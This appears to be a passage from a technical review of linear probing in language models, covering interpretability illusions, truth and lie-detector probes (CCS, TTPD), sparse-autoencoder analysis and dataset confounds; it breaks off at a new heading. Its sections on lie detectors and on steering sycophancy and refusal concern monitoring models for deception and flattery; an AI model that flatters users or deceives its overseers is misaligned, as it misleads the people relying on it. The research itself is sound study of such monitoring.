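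Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base's hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer for the source, even though the swap left the third unit unchanged. The information came from the first unit and reached the output through the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave milk to someone, and has to supply the name "Mary". They used DAS, which trains directions to make swaps succeed, to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They searched the residual stream and a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

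| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

The figures show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, and a figure above 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average. The disconnected part is the part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights. For the residual stream, the attention heads that copy the name served as a stand-in for everything that reads from it. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all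 three swaps reduced the preference for the right name.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and regarded such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argued that the third unit in the copying network would also fail the test. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

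That result depends on the vector being shorter than 1. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length gives the full change from 1 to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 as well, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The test therefore cannot tell the two apart in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader doubts about it. The result from swapping the whole block in GPT-2 doesn't depend on this test.

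Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak because swapping along the direction in the feed-forward block changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one block need not change the answer by itself when several parts of the network contribute to it.

### Different directions for detecting, steering and silencing

Even when a network uses a concept, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one to delete. In Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example, the activation is (t + d, d), where t is the signal and d is the heartbeat. A network that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs t. The table compares three directions for this network when t and d are independent.

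| Direction | Accuracy at detecting t | Change in output per unit of steering | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 1 | −d |
| (3, 1) | 77% | 0.63 | 0.4t − 0.8d |

The direction (3, 1) is the difference of means from data in which the heartbeat is stronger when t = 1. It can be used to detect the signal and steer the output, but deleting it removes only part of the signal and makes the output depend on the heartbeat. Deleting (1, 0), the direction in which t itself moves the activation, removes the whole signal but also makes the output depend on the heartbeat. Only deleting (1, −1) reduces the output to zero.

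In 2026, experiments on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) found similar differences in language models. Directions from logistic regression and the difference of means could usually detect and steer these behaviours, but deleting the directions did not always reduce them. In Gemma 2, deleting the logistic regression direction reduced refusal, but deleting the difference-of-means direction did not. The reverse was true for sycophancy in Llama 3.

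## Truth and falsehood in statements

A language model can output a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer, so researchers have tried to train probes that read truth from the activations. Between 2022 and 2024, they repeatedly changed how they trained these probes because earlier ones turned out to detect something else. Some of the clearest failures occurred when researchers added the word "not" to statements.

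### Statements with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to separate true statements from false ones. These probes are small nonlinear neural networks, but the problem found with them also affects linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the rebuilt probes on activations from LLaMA 30B, using affirmative statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". On topics left out of training, the probes were 69 to 97 per cent accurate. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

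| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. Accuracy in the last column was poor even though the training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of negated statements about the other topic.

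Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. They listed candidates, such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Researchers can rule out some of these candidates by adding data, but not all, because they can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and such statements are usually also commonly believed.

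### Training without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation for each. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To hide the last word, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". A linear probe followed by a logistic function then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of:

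[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If the probe gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss would be 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

After training, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which means CCS cannot score below 50 per cent.

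Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on pairs consisting of a simple statement and its negation. In one layer, the loss was only 0.003, but accuracy was 57 per cent. The probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but the probes in this test had a hidden layer, which can pick up differences between two groups even when their averages are equal.

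### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not favour truth.

Let h be 1 if a question has some yes-or-no property, such as having an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives h as its answer to every question. The first term of its loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever the property.

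The proof is short because the loss compares only the two members of a pair, never one question with another. The probe can therefore be right about questions on cats and wrong about questions on dogs.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answer. In the example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss only rewards probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues considered this asymmetry a flaw and instead took the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With this correction, the replacement doesn't change the loss, so any set of answers can achieve the same loss as the original probe's answers.

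These theorems show that such probes exist mathematically, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To follow h, a linear probe needs a direction along which the "Yes" text scores high when h is 1 and the "No" text scores high when h is 0. A direction for h alone would give both texts the same score, so the network has to represent whether the answer matches h.

The experiments show that networks do represent some combinations of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues used activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on film reviews with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two other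 methods that use no labels, principal components and clustering, also separated the prompts by the added word.

In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word Alice had used. With a T5 model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

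In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion but described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. On such texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic.

Even ordinary choices of wording in the prompt changed the results. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally. If the probes detected what the model knows, this instruction should have made little difference.

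CCS and principal components also gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, although principal components do not use the consistency condition. Both seem to find whichever contrast is most prominent in the activations. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, because random words and opinions do not help predict the labels. Labels therefore protect a probe against distractors like these, but not against the confounds that Levinstein and Herrmann described.

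### Moving statements from false to true

Marks and Tegmark used labels, as earlier work had, but changed both the data and the objective. They studied the LLaMA-2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and trained some probes on statements together with their negations.

The negated statements were meant to break the correlation between truth and the probability of the text. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a model assigns a high probability to "France" after both "The city of Paris is in" and "The city of Paris is not in". The correlation between truth and the probability that the largest model assigned to the text was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe trained on both kinds of statement therefore cannot use probability as a substitute for truth.

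The probe used the difference between the class means, corrected for covariance only when classifying held-out statements from the training dataset. For other datasets and for interventions, it used the plain difference. The corrected version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, and logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and normally distributed classes with equal covariance.

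To decide where to intervene, they used a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and a false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the model became more likely to answer "TRUE". Copying had an effect at the name of the city, at the end of the statement and where the model gives its answer. They chose to intervene at the end of the statement, where the activations can contain information about the whole statement.

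They then asked the model whether translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" were true, and added the probe direction to the activations for false statements. They measured the effect as a fraction:

(D_after − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Without intervention, its value is D_false for false statements and D_true for true ones. D_after is its value for false statements with the direction added. An effect of 0 means that adding the direction did not change D, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones.

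| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

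The columns give the method and the number of parameters in the model. The difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons with probes trained on true and false statements, including those from the reverse test, which moved true statements towards false. CCS had effects similar to those of logistic regression. The probes had very similar accuracies on the translations, so accuracy did not reveal these differences.

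Part of the advantage may come from the size of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the activation for the average false statement would raise the probe's output to its value for the average true one. For a probe at an angle θ to the difference of means, the resulting step is cos θ times as long as the difference of means itself, so a probe tilted by 60 degrees moves the activation half as far.

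The probes in the last row of the table were trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely one. They were bad at detecting truth in general, and worse than chance on some datasets. Yet intervening with their difference-of-means direction worked almost as well as intervening with the truth directions, which is harder to explain if the intervention changes the model's representation of truth. The test statements were all affirmative translations, for which truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95. A direction for probable text could therefore pass this test, and a test on negated statements would have been more informative. Marks and Tegmark also point out that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

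### One direction for truth and one for truth with negation

It was still unclear whether affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that, for statements about cities in LLaMA-2 13B, the direction from false to true affirmative statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones in early layers. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

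Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such patterns with two directions. Let τ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They approximate an activation as:

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic and sentence form, t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement is negated. The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. It is 1 for "The city of Paris is not in France", because Paris is in France. The direction t_P may therefore correspond to the close association between two words that Marks and Tegmark had suggested as a confound.

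Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and that μ has been subtracted from each activation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns from the first two rows of this table.

| Statements | Average activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | t_G + t_P = (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −t_G − t_P = (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | t_G − t_P = (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
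| False, negated | −t_G + t_P = (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference of means for affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P = (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the truth direction t_G. On negated statements, this probe scores false statements higher than true ones. A different training objective would not help, because τ and τp are always equal in the affirmative data and only negated statements can separate them.

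Whether the mixed probe does worse than chance on negated statements depends on the lengths of the two directions. The average score of true negated statements minus that of false ones is:

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer, the probe is wrong more often than right. If the lengths are equal, the directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles, and the probe is no better than guessing. If t_G is longer, the probe works on both kinds. The change that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers would be explained if t_P were longer in early layers and t_G in later ones.

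With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions of t_P cancel and the difference of means points along t_G. With only a few negated statements, t_P cancels only partly. If they made up a quarter of the data, the difference of means would point along t_G + 0.5t_P = (1, 1), still 45 degrees away from t_G. This may partly explain why adding some negated statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little.

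Bürger and colleagues handle such an imbalance by predicting activations from labels rather than labels from activations. They choose t_G and t_P to minimise the squared error Σ‖a − μ − τt_G − τp t_P‖². Because t_P has its own term, it does not mix into t_G even when one kind of statement is more common. The two vectors describe how the activations change with the labels, so they are patterns, not filters, in Haufe and colleagues' sense.

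Bürger and colleagues classify statements by combining their position along t_G with their position along a second direction, trained separately to detect negation, because the best threshold differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements. They trained this method, called TTPD, on LLaMA3-8B with statements about six topics.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
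| A new topic | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics once it had balanced data, so most of the improvement over the early probes came from the data. TTPD did better on new types of statement, and its advantage was larger on lies the model told in role-play.

The two-dimensional account is an approximation. After Bürger and colleagues averaged out variation unrelated to truth, two principal components explained just over 60 per cent of the remaining variance in affirmative and negated statements, and had cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P. When they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably using features specific to that topic. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but could not rule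 out that other kinds of statement would reveal more directions.

Balancing negation also leaves other confounds. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, found that many existing probes strongly track whether a response follows instructions or how likely the response is.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Recent work has turned from finding a truth direction to finding out which parts of it affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for the direction t_G in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

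h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength in the activation h. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which most strengths are zero. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to something recognisable, but it may not. The autoencoder in this study had 16,384 features.

A probe's score splits in the same way, as w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features twice. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used |∂M/∂fᵢ| averaged over the data, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's answer. Here M = logit(True) − logit(False), where a logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

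| Features at the top of each ranking | Number in both | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap is about 12 per cent, which is small but far above chance. Over all features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

Next, the researchers deleted groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation at layer 20. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements and was told to answer incorrectly. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 per cent. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply stopped it from working.

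The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. The effect of shared features peaked at 31 per cent with 96 features and fell to 10 per cent with 126, because lower-ranked features pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

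A further comparison used 16 features in each group, and included the deletion of the whole probe direction.

| Deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
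| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The whole probe direction therefore affects behaviour. The second row also limits what we can conclude from the weak result for aligned features. A feature's contribution to the score is its alignment times its strength. A feature with an alignment of 5 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.5, while one with an alignment of 1 and a strength of 20 adds 20. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account, they found 16 features that changed almost as many answers as the whole direction did. They selected these features only to reproduce the probe's score, without looking at the model's answers. So the weak result came from ranking features by alignment alone, as they acknowledge in their conclusion.

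Ranking by gradient alone did no better than ranking by alignment. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, even for a feature that is almost always inactive, so a high rank does not mean that the model relies on the feature. Deleting the shared features barely changed the probe's score, so it is doubtful that these features change answers mainly through the probe direction.

The model's answers in this setting were also unusual. Before any deletion, it answered "True" to 89 per cent of 800 sampled statements, and only 40 per cent of its answers were correct. Deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Since accuracy fell to 33 per cent, at least 70 of those 86 changes must have involved true statements. The features therefore seem to carry some information about truth and not just a general preference for "True".

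Tiwari and colleagues studied one model, one layer, one autoencoder and mainly this one task, and the autoencoder's reconstruction left out about a fifth of the activations' variation. They excluded logistic regression because its most important features depended on the strength of the penalty. When they compared the top 30 features with no penalty to the top 30 with the strongest penalty, 7 per cent of the features in either list were in both, although training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher. Emneby and colleagues found the same instability in probes for birth years.

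### Tracing a probe's score through the network

Tiwari and colleagues examined features in the layer where the probe reads the activation. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the probe's score back to features in earlier layers. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a network's feed-forward blocks compute. By replacing those blocks with transcoders, researchers can follow how each feature contributes to later ones.

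Researchers normally use this kind of tracing to explain why a model produced a particular token. Palit and colleagues traced the score of a linear probe instead. For each prompt, they made one graph of the features that lead to the probe's score and another of those that lead to the next token. They then deleted the features found in only one graph or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

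| Deleted features | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, a large part of the probe's score came from features that had no effect on the next token. The separation was much weaker for truth. Features that fed only the truth probe accounted for less than a third of its score, and most of the score depended on features that also fed the next-token prediction. Deleting the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the features specific to the truth probe did not noticeably change its score.

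Palit and colleagues' results for truth do not support the clean division they draw between circuits for "knowing and saying". Their test also used the next token as the output, and that token need not depend on whether the preceding statement is true. A feature could leave it unchanged and still matter when someone asks the model for a judgement, as in Tiwari and colleagues' task.

The tracing is more useful for showing what the truth probe responds to. One of its most informative features responds to the names of cities and countries, and Palit and colleagues interpret it as a detector of false statements about geography. Another responds to factual claims in the style of a news agency, and a third to proper names and academic institutions, which they consider specific to the dataset. A feature that responds only to place names cannot distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Vietnam",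 so part of this probe's score probably reflects the subject and style of a statement.

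## Types of reasoning, and probes that read the dataset instead

A truth probe can pick up the subject and style of its dataset along with truth. This problem is worst when each value of a concept comes from a separate dataset, because a probe can then predict every label just by recognizing the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using probes for types of reasoning in the language model Qwen3-14B.

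### Three types from three benchmarks

Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from its premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 problems of each type from existing benchmarks.

| Type | Benchmark | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | logic problems about a passage | 4 |
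| Induction | ARC-Challenge | science questions | 4 |
| Abduction | αNLI | choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

Logistic regression probes fitted to the activation at the last token of each prompt performed near chance in the early layers and reached 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32 of 40. On its own, this result would look like strong evidence that the model represents the three types of reasoning separately.

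But a probe for the benchmark's name necessarily reached 100 per cent too, because both labels divide the problems into the same three groups. A control with random labels would not have exposed this confound. Language models' activations do carry information about where a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 86 to 89 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer.

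Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format of the problems from the activations. They described each problem by its benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and used ridge regression to predict the activation from these features. After they subtracted the predictions, new probes identified the type of reasoning with 33.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format explained all of the separation between types of reasoning and that no structure specific to reasoning remained.

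### What the regression removes

This conclusion does not follow, because the regression would have removed a genuine reasoning signal too. Without a penalty, a regression that includes the benchmark leaves every benchmark with an average activation of zero. Each benchmark corresponds to one type of reasoning, so all three types then have the same average. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then beat a constant guess, apart from chance differences in the sample. A ridge penalty only makes the removal slightly incomplete.

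Suppose one coordinate of the activation encoded the type of reasoning perfectly and did not vary with format, with the value −1 for deductive problems, 0 for inductive ones and 1 for abductive ones. The regression would subtract these values, leaving zero for every problem. Accuracy would fall to chance whether the model represented reasoning, format or both, so the fall to 33.5 per cent is not evidence for any of these possibilities.

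Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest dropping the benchmark and regressing on only the number of options and the response length. This would not solve the problem either, because only the abductive problems have two options, so removing the option count also removes the average difference between abduction and the other two types. LogiQA and ARC would probably remain separable, since a probe restricted to those two benchmarks was almost perfect, but they differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in reasoning.

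The option count also predicts the type of reasoning better than they report. They give 33.3 per cent accuracy for a classifier that uses only the option count, but one that answered "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would be right on 500 of the 750 problems, or 66.7 per cent.

The imperfect labels support their view better. ARC questions may involve several types of reasoning, so the predictions of a probe that responded only to reasoning should differ from some of the benchmark labels. Perfect accuracy therefore suggests that the probe's score depends at least partly on the benchmark. It doesn't show whether the activations also contain a reasoning signal.

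Regression can also cause the opposite error. Neuroscientists use it to remove confounds from brain recordings. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) compares it with counterbalancing, which selects data so that the confound and the label are unrelated. In *Confound-leakage* (2023), Hamdan, Love and colleagues warned that removing a confound can leak information about it into the features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a likely example, in which removing sex, age and education made predictions of test scores slightly better instead of worse.

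### The steering test

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the directions between types affected the model's answers. They added the difference of means between two types to the activations at layer 32 while the model retried problems it had got wrong. The model solved 40.0 per cent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286).

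The test used at most 15 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. With 20 random directions, the p-value could fall below 0.05 only if none of them did as well as the chosen direction. The measure is also indirect, because switching the model from deduction to abduction does not necessarily correct a wrong answer. Sahoo and colleagues report that the type of reasoning shifted about as often with random directions as with the chosen one, but give no figures.

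Their other evidence comes from the model's written reasoning. They compared each response with a description of each type of reasoning and assigned it to the most similar one. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label in 42.5 per cent of cases, which they took as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way across the benchmarks. But 42.5 per cent is about five standard errors above chance, so the responses did differ somewhat between benchmarks. The measure is crude and may have missed larger differences in reasoning, and the differences it detected may come from the benchmarks' subjects.

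### A crossed dataset

To separate reasoning from format, researchers need a crossed dataset, in which every type of reasoning appears in every format. Suppose a network has a single activation coordinate. Deduction adds 1 to it and abduction subtracts 1, while an exam passage adds 3 and a short story subtracts 3.

| Problem | Activation | After removing format, confounded data | After removing format, crossed data |
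|---|---|---|---|
| deduction in an exam passage | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| deduction in a short story | −2 | not included | 1 |
| abduction in an exam passage | 2 | not included | −1 |
| abduction in a short story | −4 | 0 | −1 |

In the confounded data, each format has only one type of reasoning, so subtracting the format's average removes everything, including the effect of reasoning. In the crossed data, the format averages are 3 and −3, and subtracting them leaves only the effect of reasoning.

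The two new kinds of problem also test the original probe. Trained on the confounded data, it would learn to answer "deduction" whenever the activation is positive, and would get both new kinds wrong. These errors would show that its score depends on format, even though a probe trained on the crossed data after the regression could identify the type of reasoning perfectly. In a real network, researchers could train a probe on some formats and test it on another. Success would show that the type is decodable in a form the formats share, but not that the network uses it.

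Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, come close to such a dataset for two of the types. They built 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems from the same 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag". Given the rule that everything in the bag was white, a deductive problem goes from "the balls were in the bag" to "the balls are white", and an abductive problem goes the other way. All the problems have three answer options, but the abductive instructions ask for an explanation and the deductive ones for a conclusion, so a probing study would need several wordings of each.

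*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) similarly generates inductive and abductive questions about the same fictional worlds. Such datasets are uncommon. According to the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), most benchmarks isolate one type of reasoning. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) again uses a different symbolic task for each type.

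Even partly crossed data can reveal that a classifier relies on where its examples came from. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained an image network to distinguish mutant mice from normal ones using skull scans from 23 studies. The network was 87 per cent accurate, but so was a classifier given only the study each scan came from. In studies that scanned both kinds of mouse, the network misclassified 68 per cent of normal mice as mutants, compared with 4 per cent in studies without mutants.

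Schuler and Schuler then balanced the two groups within each study, by strain, sex and stage of life, and retrained the network. Its AUROC within these groups averaged 0.77 to 0.79. The original accuracy had come largely from recognising the study, but some signal remained without that information. The remaining signal could reflect differences in scanning within a study instead of skull shape.

### Baselines built from surface text

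When no crossed dataset is available, researchers often compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. The simplest such classifier takes word counts as input instead of activations, usually with less weight on words that occur in most texts. A stronger one uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to represent what a sentence means.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess. This is a useful minimum, but a prompt's activations are computed from its text, so the text already contains whatever the probe finds. Beating word counts shows that the network has made something easier to extract from its activations than from word counts. That something might be the concept, or a confound such as writing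 style that word counts capture poorly. Beating a text baseline therefore could not have established the original claim about reasoning types.

The advantage of probes over word counts varies by concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from activations and 0.83 from counts of words and word pairs, which handle sarcasm and phrases like "not bad" poorly. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. A small gap leaves little evidence that the probe detects more than surface wording, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording, since sycophantic answers may use distinctive words.

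The baseline also needs access to the same text as the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision beat a text baseline by a modest margin before the model reasoned and by a much larger one afterwards. But the baseline saw only the prompt, while the later probes could also pick up what the model had written in its reasoning.

### Misleading queries

A more demanding test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to probes for what a user's query requires. The paper sorts queries into eight classes by three yes-or-no properties: whether the model must look up outside information, whether it must process the information (by calculating or comparing, for example), and whether it must change something, such as making a booking.

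Half of their 1,600 training queries came from a corpus in which some classes were tied to particular benchmarks, much as in the reasoning study. The other half came from a crossed design, in which each group of eight queries shared a scenario, such as managing a calendar, and contained one query from each class. The main test set included queries from new benchmarks and scenarios from five domains absent from the crossed half.

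They also wrote 220 misleading queries. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the query already contains the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and of the best text baseline in each row.

| Property | Probe, ordinary test | Probe, misleading queries | Best text baseline, misleading queries |
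|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 60.5% | 38.6% |

Among the text baselines, word counts had the best joint score on misleading queries, at 38.6 per cent, while sentence embeddings scored 37.3 per cent. On the ordinary test, they scored 83.3 and 84.1 per cent respectively. The probe's lead over word counts therefore doubled, from about 11 points to 22, when wording was unreliable. Probes on three other language models scored between 58 and 62 per cent on the misleading queries.

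This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the surface cues available to the baselines. But the fall from 94 to 60 per cent suggests that the probes' scores also depend on wording, particularly for the first two properties. The score for the third property fell much less, partly because Choo and colleagues labelled it by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user intends to book one. They did not test whether the models use any of these directions to choose tools.

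### Nuisance controls for benchmark contamination

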